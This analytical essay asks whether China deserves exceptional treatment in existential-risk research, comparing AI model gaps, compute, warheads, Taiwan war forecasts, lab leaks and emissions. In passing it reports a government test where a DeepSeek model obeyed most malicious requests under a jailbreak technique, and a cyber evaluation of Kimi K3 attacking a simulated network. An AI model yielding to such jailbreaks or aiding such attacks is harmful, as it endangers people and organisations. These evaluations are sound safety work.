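# Should China be treated as an exceptional case in existential-risk and global-priorities research?

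## What it means to single out China

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Global-priorities research is broader. Its researchers try to work out which of the world's problems deserve the most effort, based on how large each problem is, how few people work on it and how much more work would help. Writers in both fields often single out China as the rival of the United States in artificial intelligence, the most likely opponent in a great-power war, or the government whose consent is essential for any global agreement to hold. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many of these researchers publish, has a topic page called *China*, with posts on subjects including nuclear warheads, AI chips and farmed fish. One post, from 2018, recommends becoming a China specialist as a career.

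"Exceptional" can also describe how a nation sees itself, and this use is easy to confuse with the one discussed here. Sinica Podcast's *High Stakes* compares American exceptionalism, the belief that American values hold for everyone, with a Chinese belief in a special national destiny. A country can hold such a belief about itself and still be an ordinary case for a risk analyst.

Suppose an analyst is writing a short report on the risk from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. She worries that some developer will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and soon afterwards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. The developer might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Or there might be a loss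 of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop the systems. In one draft, her main sentence is "If China builds superintelligence first, it could dominate the world or lose control of what it built." In another, it begins "If any state or company near the frontier builds superintelligence first".

The general sentence already covers China, so naming China adds nothing unless the analyst believes something further about China in particular. But the two drafts lead to different advice. The draft about China points towards tighter export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or related technology abroad) and faster work in American laboratories. The general draft points towards inspecting those laboratories, because they are near the frontier too.

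Real documents mix the two wordings. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company that makes the Claude models, urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It focuses on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". Further down, the company describes its concern as "any powerful authoritarian political systems" with access to such AI. The two statements are compatible, but the broader one applies to more governments than China's, and neither applies to a private company or an elected government that misuses its lead. (Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers it writes about.)

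### Five claims under one word

"China is exceptional" can stand for at least five claims. Each needs its own evidence and would justify its own kind of special treatment.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Treatment it would support |
|---|---|---|
| **Share:** an unusual part of the risk runs through China | Frontier developers, chips, warheads and high-risk laboratories, counted beside those of other countries | Attention in proportion to the share, and a seat for China in any agreement |
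| **Aims:** its leaders want something unusual, such as world domination or superintelligence at any price | Plans, budgets, orders and past conduct | Deterrence, and denial of key technology |
| **Handling:** it manages the risks unusually badly or unusually well | Safety tests, laws, enforcement, accident records | Help with safety if badly; imitation if well |
| **Future:** a world it led would be unusually bad | How it governs now, how far that would spread and last, and what another leader would do instead | Effort to stop it from leading, even at some cost in other risks |
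| **Understanding:** the researchers know it unusually poorly | Failed forecasts, thin sourcing, few readers of Chinese | Specialists, translation and Track 2 dialogue (unofficial talks between experts who cannot commit their governments) |

These treatments can conflict. If Chinese developers test their models carelessly, the obvious response is to share good safety methods with them. But if a future under Chinese leadership would be much worse than the alternatives, the obvious response is to keep those developers behind, and close technical contact might help them catch up. An analyst who has established only that China is "exceptional" does not yet know which response to recommend.

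Evidence about one row also doesn't carry over to the next. Anthropic cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, against 8% for American reference models. That is evidence about handling, and striking if it is typical, but it isn't evidence about what leaders in Beijing want, since a careless company can work under a cautious government. The same caution applies to reassuring findings. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders and found experts in both countries worried about AGI and about systems that escape human control. Those statements make it harder to claim that Chinese experts are indifferent to the danger,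 but they don't show that Chinese or American laboratories act on the worry.

Handling may also differ from one risk to another, so a verdict on AI need not hold for pandemics or nuclear weapons. Official language is a weak guide to what a country's specialists work on. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025), subtitled "China ticks two boxes out of four", found that only a handful of articles in six leading foreign-affairs journals in 2024 discussed, to a limited extent, the global crisis set out in a Chinese policy document from the year before.

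The most common mistake is to infer what China would do abroad from how it governs at home. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects statements by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Ted Cruz and others on why America must win in AI, and finds three different fears in them: that China might overthrow or control other governments, that it might win a contest of wealth and prestige so that other countries copy its institutions, or that it might merely make its own regime impossible to overthrow. The post accepts that China rejects liberal government but still calls the fear of conquest unfounded.

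*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay from February 2026, also argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic, and that the question for other countries is whether a state is aggressive. This is a sound objection to inferring a state's aims from how it rules at home, but a weaker reason to set repression aside. The essay discusses Amodei's concession that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression. For a researcher who counts every person's future equally, those people are a large part of what is at stake, so permanent repression inside China would bear on the claim about the future even if China never invaded another country.

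People also draw too much from evidence about share. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees that AI surveillance deserves concern but calls it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to the entrenchment of repression around the world. He compares this to the earlier expectation that the internet would spread democracy. Showing that other countries will become like China requires more evidence than a count of China's good models.

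The claim about understanding differs from the other four because it concerns the researchers more than China. If it is true, it lowers confidence in every other answer, including the reassuring ones. It is a reason to study China more, but not to treat China as more dangerous in the meantime.

### The equal-criteria test

The equal-criteria test is an easy way to check any of these claims. The analyst writes down the reason for singling out China without naming the country, then checks whether it also fits other states or companies, called comparators, when they are judged on the same measure as China. If it does, she has to give them the same treatment or find a narrower reason.

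China is a nuclear-armed state with frontier AI, but so is the United States, so this is a reason to give special attention to both countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the two countries at the forefront of AI development both have nuclear weapons, which is one of their grounds for doubting that either would go to war to stop the other's AI programme. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) likewise attributes most of the world's progress in AI to the two countries together. This reason would therefore justify a chapter on China only in a report that also had a chapter on the United States. A looser definition of "frontier" would also include France, which has nuclear weapons and the AI developer Mistral.

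A defender of the China chapter could narrow the reason by adding "and governed by a single party". That leaves only China on the list, but the argument then depends entirely on the added words, which belong with the claims about aims or the future. Having warheads and models doesn't show that one-party rule makes either worse. The defender could instead add "and our rival", but to a reader in Beijing that describes the United States. An American official can reasonably argue this way because her job is to protect one country, but research that is supposed to weigh the interests of all humanity needs a reason that holds wherever the reader lives.

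Some reasons for fearing China pass the test but also apply to other countries. One is that a government could use AI to make its own power permanent. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators inside the United States. Even Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a firm supporter of export controls, holds democracies to a version of this standard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants them to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. China may still be the worst case on this measure, which would be consistent with the test.

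China should also be compared with companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to build AGI or superintelligence is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. This view contradicts the race narrative, which is the claim that the United States and China are competing to get there first and that one of them must win. If this view is right, "an actor racing to build AGI" describes several American firms better than it describes the Chinese state.

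Applying the same measure to every country does not guarantee a fair comparison. *China Derangement Syndrome* compares Chinese military spending of 1.7% of GDP with 2.1% for France and 3.4% for the United States, and China's one base abroad with more than 700 American ones, and concludes that China is not an aggressive power. A commenter replied that one must first control for capability. Keeping an army at home is not evidence of restraint if the country has no means of sending it across an ocean. The post partly concedes this with the example of a European in 1895 who looked at America's tiny army and saw no threat. The objection means that past conduct is a poor guide to what any country would do with much greater power, though it doesn't show that China is aggressive.

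### Two ways to get it wrong

The test guards against treating China differently without a relevant difference, as when a report blames China for a danger that any developer near the frontier would pose. It also guards against uniform treatment that hides a real difference. Writing "any state or company near the frontier" can be lazy, even though it sounds fair. American regulators could impose a rule on American developers, but binding Chinese developers to it would require Beijing's agreement, and a proposal that ignores this leaves out its hardest step.

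Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are another case. Anthropic writes that Chinese laboratories often release models with dangerous uses in this form, and that users can then remove the safeguards. If so, monitoring developers' servers for misuse would work for closed American models but fail for many Chinese ones. The company adds that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, so the difference may be fading. Unlike a rule for Chinese developers, a rule for developers who release weights would not need rewriting if the difference disappeared, and it would also cover American firms that release them.

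Outside AI, Franceschini and Loubere, in *Global China as Method* (2022), describe both errors in debates about Chinese labour rights, surveillance and the mass internment in Xinjiang. Essentialism is their term for refusing any comparison on the ground that authoritarian China and the liberal democracies are different in kind. Whataboutism is the reply that criticism of China is hypocritical because other countries do bad things too, as if wrongs on the two sides cancelled out. They grant some truth to both, since China does have a particular history and the charges against other countries may be accurate. Someone who rejects all comparison will probably hear the equal-criteria test as whataboutism, but the test uses comparison to extend the inquiry rather than end it. A bad safety record at an American company does not excuse a bad one in China, and under the test both count as problems.

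Much of this literature comes from the United States and Britain, and it often treats the American case as an unstated norm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology leaders, investors and foundations appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. It names CSET and RAND among the influences, two research organisations that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites the AI Now Institute's observation that people commonly justify the urgency of "beating" China by assuming that America would build better values into its AI. The paper calls that outlook "admittedly Euro- and US-centric".

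An unstated norm does harm when it leads an analysis to leave out a case. Anthropic offers two scenarios for 2028, one in which America has defended its lead and one in which China has caught up or overtaken it. It offers none in which America leads and things still go badly. ChinAI objects to the choice of two scenarios for broader reasons, but this omission matters most for judging China's place, because no one can call the danger of a Chinese lead unusual without first estimating the danger of an American one.

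## Measuring how much of each risk runs through China

The claim about share is the easiest of the five to test because an analyst can count much of the evidence, though deciding what to count is harder. China holds about 6% of the warheads in the world's military stockpiles and emits about a third of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but it has built none of the models that have led the world in AI since 2023. None of these figures measures China's share of a risk, though emissions come closest because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. The risk from warheads depends on how likely someone is to fire them, and that depends on disputes that warhead counts don't measure.

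It is better to define China's share of a risk as the part that would disappear if China had no role in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst puts the chance of a great-power war by 2050 at 20% and thinks half of that comes from a possible war between the United States and China. Without China the risk falls to 10% or lower, so China's share is at least half. Without the United States it falls by at least as much, and probably by more, since a war between the United States and Russia would also be ruled out. Half of the war risk may well run through China, but the same would be true of the United States. The shares can add up to more than 100% when a danger needs two parties, because the same war counts toward both.

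About 17% of the world's people live in China, so it would rank near the top of many lists of national totals even if it were otherwise ordinary. Totals show whose cooperation a solution needs, but analysts need per-person figures to tell whether China behaves unusually, and trends to tell whether today's answer will last.

### The gap in AI models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

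These figures in months are converted from points. In December 2025 China's DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7.4 points comes to a little over six months. Epoch publishes a range for each score, and depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares, the gap could be as short as six weeks or as long as 14 months. Both extremes are unlikely, but the uncertainty is large enough that a difference of one month means little.

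CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, itself and estimated that it was about eight months behind. It used a method from the statistics of school examinations, which gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the American and Chinese trends over time. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have a better than 90% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

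DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with American models that were only two months old. Most of the difference between this and CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI is part of a rival government, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public, so developers had little chance to prepare for those two. Its estimate is also close to Epoch's.

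Other widely reported figures make the gap look tiny, but a small percentage difference can hide a long delay, especially near the top of a test where every good model scores well. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3%. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), this figure came from the LiveBench benchmark, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. CAISI's mathematics result is also a gap of 3%, for a model that it placed eight months behind. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

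Rankings of AI models go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Artificial Analysis then changed its method, and by late November the top American model scored 65 on the index and the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The nine-month figure in its headline is a guess about the possible effect of tighter chip rules and better protection against copying.

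Most of the broader measurements put the lag between six and eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind, and at least four, adding that the months are "denser now". If progress is speeding up, a constant lag in months means a growing difference in ability.

A seven-month lag doesn't necessarily distinguish a Chinese developer from an American one, since the American company xAI has at times been more than 11 months behind the frontier trend on Epoch's index. In spring 2025, the Chinese model Qwen3, from Alibaba, scored 139.4 on the index, closer to the 134.9 of France's Mistral Medium 3 than to the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3. Mistral's score was very uncertain, though, and the comparison is old.

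### Open-weight models

Two shorter estimates are often used to represent the national gap. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

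Epoch's figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Some open-weight models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some of China's best are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which customers can use only through the company's servers. China could therefore be more than four months behind if the best open model in some month were American, or less if China's best model were closed. AISI did test Chinese models, but only two and only on hacking. Neither figure measures how Chinese models compare on other work, such as science or long office tasks.

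Even Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap depends on how the gap is measured. Epoch also puts the gap at eight index points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures probably differ because new models raise the frontier in jumps. An analyst can date a trailing model by the next frontier model above it or the next one below, and the two methods give different gaps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both series and measure the distance between them. Analysts should check that two published gaps used the same method before comparing them.

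China's lead among open-weight models is much clearer than its place in the overall ranking. According to Counterpoint Research, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the only open-weight models to score above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, while the best from outside China, made by the American company Nvidia, scored 38. Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first among open-weight models in November, but Tom's Hardware noted that among smaller models, a new American one had caught up with Alibaba's.

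A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it and removed the guardrails, a risk that Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also raises. For this kind of misuse, the best downloadable model matters more than the best model overall, and at present the best downloadable model is usually Chinese. China's share of this risk would pass to an American company if that company published stronger weights.

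Kimi K3 is clearly behind the best American models at cyberattacks, but it can still be dangerous. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20. But it finished the network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. This shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly protected company network by itself, but not that it could break into a well-run company, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

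### Computing power and other inputs

The United States' lead over China looks larger in chips than in models. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, placed about 75% of the computing power they could identify in the United States and about 15% in China. The dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose what they have. Estimates of the computing power used to train individual models also show an American lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that China's Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. The Grok 4 figure, which Epoch marks as speculative, is more than a hundred times the Kimi figure.

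Chinese developers also rent chips in other Asian countries, so the share of chips located in China understates what they can use. The United States has recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Chinese chips don't yet make up the shortfall. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision format used for running models, compared with 50 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin.

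Countries can be ranked in almost any order on AI, depending on which input is measured. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several inputs that people cite as signs that China is about to pull ahead. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, material. Qian thinks Chinese developers are held back by a lack of advanced chips and memory. If that is right, China's electricity supply is a poor guide to its future models, because China already has enough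 electricity.

Stanford's 2026 report counted 50 American AI models and 30 Chinese ones, and put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's summary (2026). China led in scientific publications.

On nearly all these measures, the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Späth (2026) concludes in *The Great AI Game* that no other state can realistically secure its own access to every layer of the industry, from chips to models, however much it spends. This supports treating China as one of two exceptional cases, with the United States as the larger.

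China's share of AI risk depends on which danger one has in mind. If the danger is that the first developer of superintelligence will dominate everyone else, most of the present risk runs through American companies, because they are ahead. China contributes to that risk because it might overtake them and because its presence may lead developers to rush. If the danger is losing control of an AI, China's being behind offers little protection. A Chinese laboratory that reached a dangerous level of capability half a year after an American one would still add its own chance of an accident, which would depend on how carefully it worked.

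### Great-power war

China is a distant third in number of nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Russia had 4,309 warheads in its military stockpile, the United States 3,700, China 600, France 290 and Britain 225. Russia and the United States together held 83% of the world's stockpile. These figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which would add more than a thousand each to the Russian and American totals.

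China is an outlier in the growth of its nuclear arsenal but not in its size. The same institute's estimate for China was 410 warheads at the start of 2023, and no other country's arsenal has been growing as fast. In a report published in December 2025, the Pentagon expected China to pass 1,000 by 2030. That would still be little more than a quarter of the present American stockpile, and China has far fewer warheads per person than France.

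Warhead counts are also a poor measure of the harm a country could do. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people through famine, and smoke from a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion. Other scientists dispute how much soot such wars would send into the upper atmosphere. But if the estimates are even roughly right, 600 warheads are easily enough to cause a global catastrophe, and India and Pakistan, with fewer than 200 each, also belong on the list.

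The case for special attention to China rests more on Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States supplies it with weapons and leaves open whether it would fight. There are few other places where two nuclear-armed great powers might plausibly start shooting at each other directly, the most obvious being the border between Russia and NATO. Technology could make such a crisis worse. If China adopts a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, its leaders will have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, and they might mistake an American strike on North Korea for one on north-eastern China. The United States can already launch on warning, so a false alarm is a danger on both sides.

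### What happened to the "50/50" forecast

The probability of a war between the United States and China is easy to get wrong. In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with Pradyumna Prasad. They argued that China was badly understudied for a country so important to catastrophic risk. The post's summary originally said that the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was even odds of a US-China war by 2050.

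A reader pointed out that the Metaculus forecast covered war between any two of the ten countries with the largest military budgets, a group that included Russia, India, Japan, Germany and South Korea as well as the United States and China. Ten countries make 45 possible pairs. Dividing the 50% equally among them would give the United States and China only about 1%, which is surely too low, since some pairs are more likely to fight than others. But the question did not measure how much of the 50% came from that pair.

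The reader offered figures that did concern the two countries. Metaculus forecasts put the chance of a US-China war by 2035 at 16%, and the chance of a conflict between them with more than 100 deaths before 2050 at 53%. The reader put the chance of a serious war by 2050 at 10 to 20%. Schneider and Prasad accepted the correction and said they had written the summary at the last minute. The summary now gives even odds of a conflict with more than 100 deaths by 2050, and perhaps a 15% chance of a war on the scale they were considering.

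The two new numbers are for very different events. A collision between warships followed by an exchange of fire could kill more than 100 people and be over in a day. The mildest war in the post involves roughly 25,000 American and Chinese deaths and more than 200,000 in Taiwan. Because there are many small conflicts and only a few huge ones, much of the 53% probability comes from conflicts with death tolls between those two levels.

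The correction greatly changes the expected harm. Schneider and Prasad described three conventional wars and estimated the years of healthy life lost in each, including those lost to famine and poverty in other countries.

| Scenario | Likelihood if war breaks out | Loss (millions of life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Short war confined to Taiwan and East Asia | 65% | 104 |
| Limited war of more than 18 months | 25% | 1,170 |
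| Total conventional war of more than 18 months | 5% | 3,338 |
| Weighted average | | 527 |

Multiplying the average loss of 527 million life-years by a 15% chance of war gives an expected loss of 79 million. The misread forecast of 50% would have given about 263 million, more than three times as much.

The table's three likelihoods add up to 95%, and elsewhere the post gives the limited war a 30% chance, which would raise the average to 585 million. The post's summary warns of a loss of "over 2 billion life years in the combatant countries", but only the total war reaches that level, and Schneider and Prasad gave that scenario a one-in-twenty chance even if a war began. They did call the numbers very rough. About nine-tenths of the harm in the short war comes from famine and extreme poverty rather than from the fighting, so the result depends mainly on what happens to world trade.

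The post also cites a Metaculus forecast of a 40% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2050. If all serious US-China wars began that way, the reader's forecast of 10 to 20% would imply that America fights in between a quarter and half of the invasions. This is only a consistency check, because the two forecasts come from different people, but it does show that the risk depends on whether America decides to fight as well as whether China decides to invade.

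All of these forecasts are from 2022. Schneider replied that most of the Metaculus questions on war with China had barely moved before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that summer, which lowered his confidence in them. An analyst who needs a number today could start from 10 to 20% by 2050, with wide error bars. She should keep it separate from any estimate of existential risk, because a conventional war would not end humanity. Such a war would matter for existential risk mainly if it became nuclear, or if fear of it led governments to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating on other threats. The life-years in the table do not include those effects.

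### Engineered pandemics

The evidence on biological risk is much thinner. An engineered pandemic could come from a state weapons programme, a terrorist group or an accident in a laboratory that modifies viruses. No official body publishes a count of experiments that could start one.

Laboratories are the easiest thing to count. The Global BioLabs project, run by researchers in Britain and the United States, listed 69 laboratories at the highest level of containment across 27 countries in its 2023 report, including those planned or under construction. China has only a handful, fewer than the United States. Such lists are a weak guide to danger because risky work with modified viruses is also done in the thousands of laboratories with lower levels of containment.

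Accident records seem more relevant, and some of the Chinese cases are alarming. The SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and caused a small outbreak. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou released the bacterium *Brucella* into the air and infected more than 10,000 people, probably the largest known laboratory or factory leak by number of infections. But *Brucella* rarely spreads from person to person, so this leak could not have started a pandemic. Leaks have also happened elsewhere. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978, and anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people the following year. SARS also infected laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003.

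A simple count of recorded accidents would make the West look worse than China. Records for 1975 to 2016 include between 60 and 70 accidental exposures to highly contagious pathogens, with a disproportionate number in the United States and Europe, probably because those countries report their accidents. No sensible figure per head can be calculated for China, because nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the records. A short list of Chinese incidents could reflect either a good safety record or a cover-up, though someone who already suspects a cover-up will take it as proof of one.

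Covid-19 could outweigh all the other cases combined. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and investigators have not settled how it began. If it began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan, the worst accident in history happened in China, and China accounts for close to 100% of the harm from laboratory accidents. If it began with an infected animal, it is not evidence about laboratory risk. An analyst can give each origin a probability but should not infer a trend from a single event.

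China stands out less when the risk is a deliberate biological attack. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In its yearly arms control reports, the US State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes now. It expresses concern about Chinese research but does not conclude that China has such a programme. The State Department is not a neutral judge of any of the three, but even on its account China isn't the leading suspect. Private attackers have also come from elsewhere, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to spread anthrax in 1993.

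China may matter more to biological risk through AI. If open-weight models become good enough to help an amateur make a pathogen, and the best of them are Chinese, part of the biological risk in every country will depend on Chinese developers. That share would result from their position in AI and would not measure the risk from China's own laboratories.

### Climate change

Few researchers expect climate change alone to cause human extinction, but many think it could make wars, famines and other disasters more likely. Climate change has the best data of the four risks, but China's share of the risk still depends on the measure used.

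China has the largest total emissions of any country. It emitted about 32% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024, according to the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists. The United States emitted 13% and India 8%. China's share is larger than those of the United States, India and the European Union combined, so no plan to limit warming can work without China.

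China's emissions per person are not exceptional. At between eight and nine tonnes, they are well above the world average of just under five and above the European Union's, but far below America's 14 or so. Several Gulf states emit much more per person than America does. Assigning the emissions from China's exported goods to the buyers would lower China's total by roughly a tenth.

Warming depends on all the carbon dioxide that has accumulated in the air, so past emissions matter as well as current ones. Since 1850 the United States has emitted about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and China about a seventh. China's share is growing because its yearly emissions are now much larger than those of the United States.

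For most of this century, China accounted for more than half of the growth in world emissions, but this has changed recently. For 2025, the Global Carbon Project projected a rise of 0.4% in China, against 1.4% in India and 1.9% in the United States. One year is too short to show that Chinese emissions have peaked, and China still emits 32% of the world's total. China also makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, which reduce emissions wherever people install them. A fair account of its share should include this, although nobody can say exactly how many of those panels other countries would otherwise have made.

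### Where China is first, one of two or one of many

| Risk and measure | China | Main comparators | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI:** best models | Mostly 6 to 8 months behind | United States ahead; France and others behind | One of two |
| **AI:** computing power | About 15% of identified capacity (2025) | United States about 75% | One of two, far behind |
| **AI:** strongest open-weight models | Holds the top place (November 2026) | American developers, Mistral | First |
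| **War:** conflict over Taiwan | 10 to 20% chance of a serious US-China war by 2050 (2022 estimate) | United States, with the same share | One of two |
| **War:** warheads in stockpile | 600 (January 2025) | Russia 4,309; United States 3,700; France 290 | One of many |
| **War:** growth in warheads | About 100 a year from 2023 to 2025 | No other arsenal growing as fast | First |
| **Pandemics:** laboratories and known accidents | A handful of top-level laboratories; serious leaks, poor reporting | United States, Europe, Russia | One of many, unless Covid-19 came from a laboratory |
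| **Climate:** yearly carbon dioxide | About 32% (2024) | United States 13%; India 8% | First |
| **Climate:** carbon dioxide per head | 8 to 9 tonnes | United States about 14; world just under 5 | One of many |
| **Climate:** carbon dioxide since 1850 | About a seventh | United States about a quarter | One of many |

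## Judging whether China is racing to superintelligence

A country a few months behind the leader in AI could be trying to win, or it could want useful AI for its factories and get good models along the way. Counts of its models and chips don't show which. Advice on how fast the United States should develop AI depends on which aim China has. If Beijing is racing to superintelligence, an American pause could give it the lead, but if it isn't, American haste could start a race that Beijing hadn't planned to join.

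The governments of nearly all large economies want to do well in AI, so "racing" needs a narrow meaning. In a state-led race, a government aims to reach AGI or superintelligence first and gives up other things to do so. Five kinds of evidence would bear on whether China is racing in this sense, but each also has a more ordinary explanation.

| Evidence | What a state-led race would look like | Ordinary explanation |
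|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Plans or speeches that make AGI or superintelligence a target, with a date | A general wish to lead in technology |
| Computing power | The state gathers advanced chips for one project or a few chosen developers | A national system for sharing spare capacity |
| Spending | Public money for training frontier models, on the scale of the top American companies | Subsidies for chips, robots and factories |
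| Secrecy | Leading laboratories stop publishing research and releasing models | Protection of trade secrets |
| Personnel controls | Researchers move to closed sites or can't leave the country | Fear of losing staff to foreign firms |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a large budget, secrecy and controls on staff, but no public American plan mentioned a bomb. If China's public plans don't mention superintelligence, that is therefore weak evidence that it isn't racing to build it, unless the other signs are missing too.

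### The case that Beijing is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He adds that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe their own AI development.

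Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and thought today's methods were a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. They did want ordinary businesses to use AI, to help move the economy away from cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in an effort like the Manhattan Project.

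Official plans mostly fit this account. AI Plus, the strategy the State Council (China's cabinet) published in August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its best-known target is a penetration rate of more than 90% for new AI devices and agents by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is less loaded than the English one and translates more directly as "general-purpose" AI.

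AI is prominent in the five-year plan. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) found 52 mentions of it, five times as many as five years earlier, and a full chapter on computing power. But the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all mattered because so many people used them.

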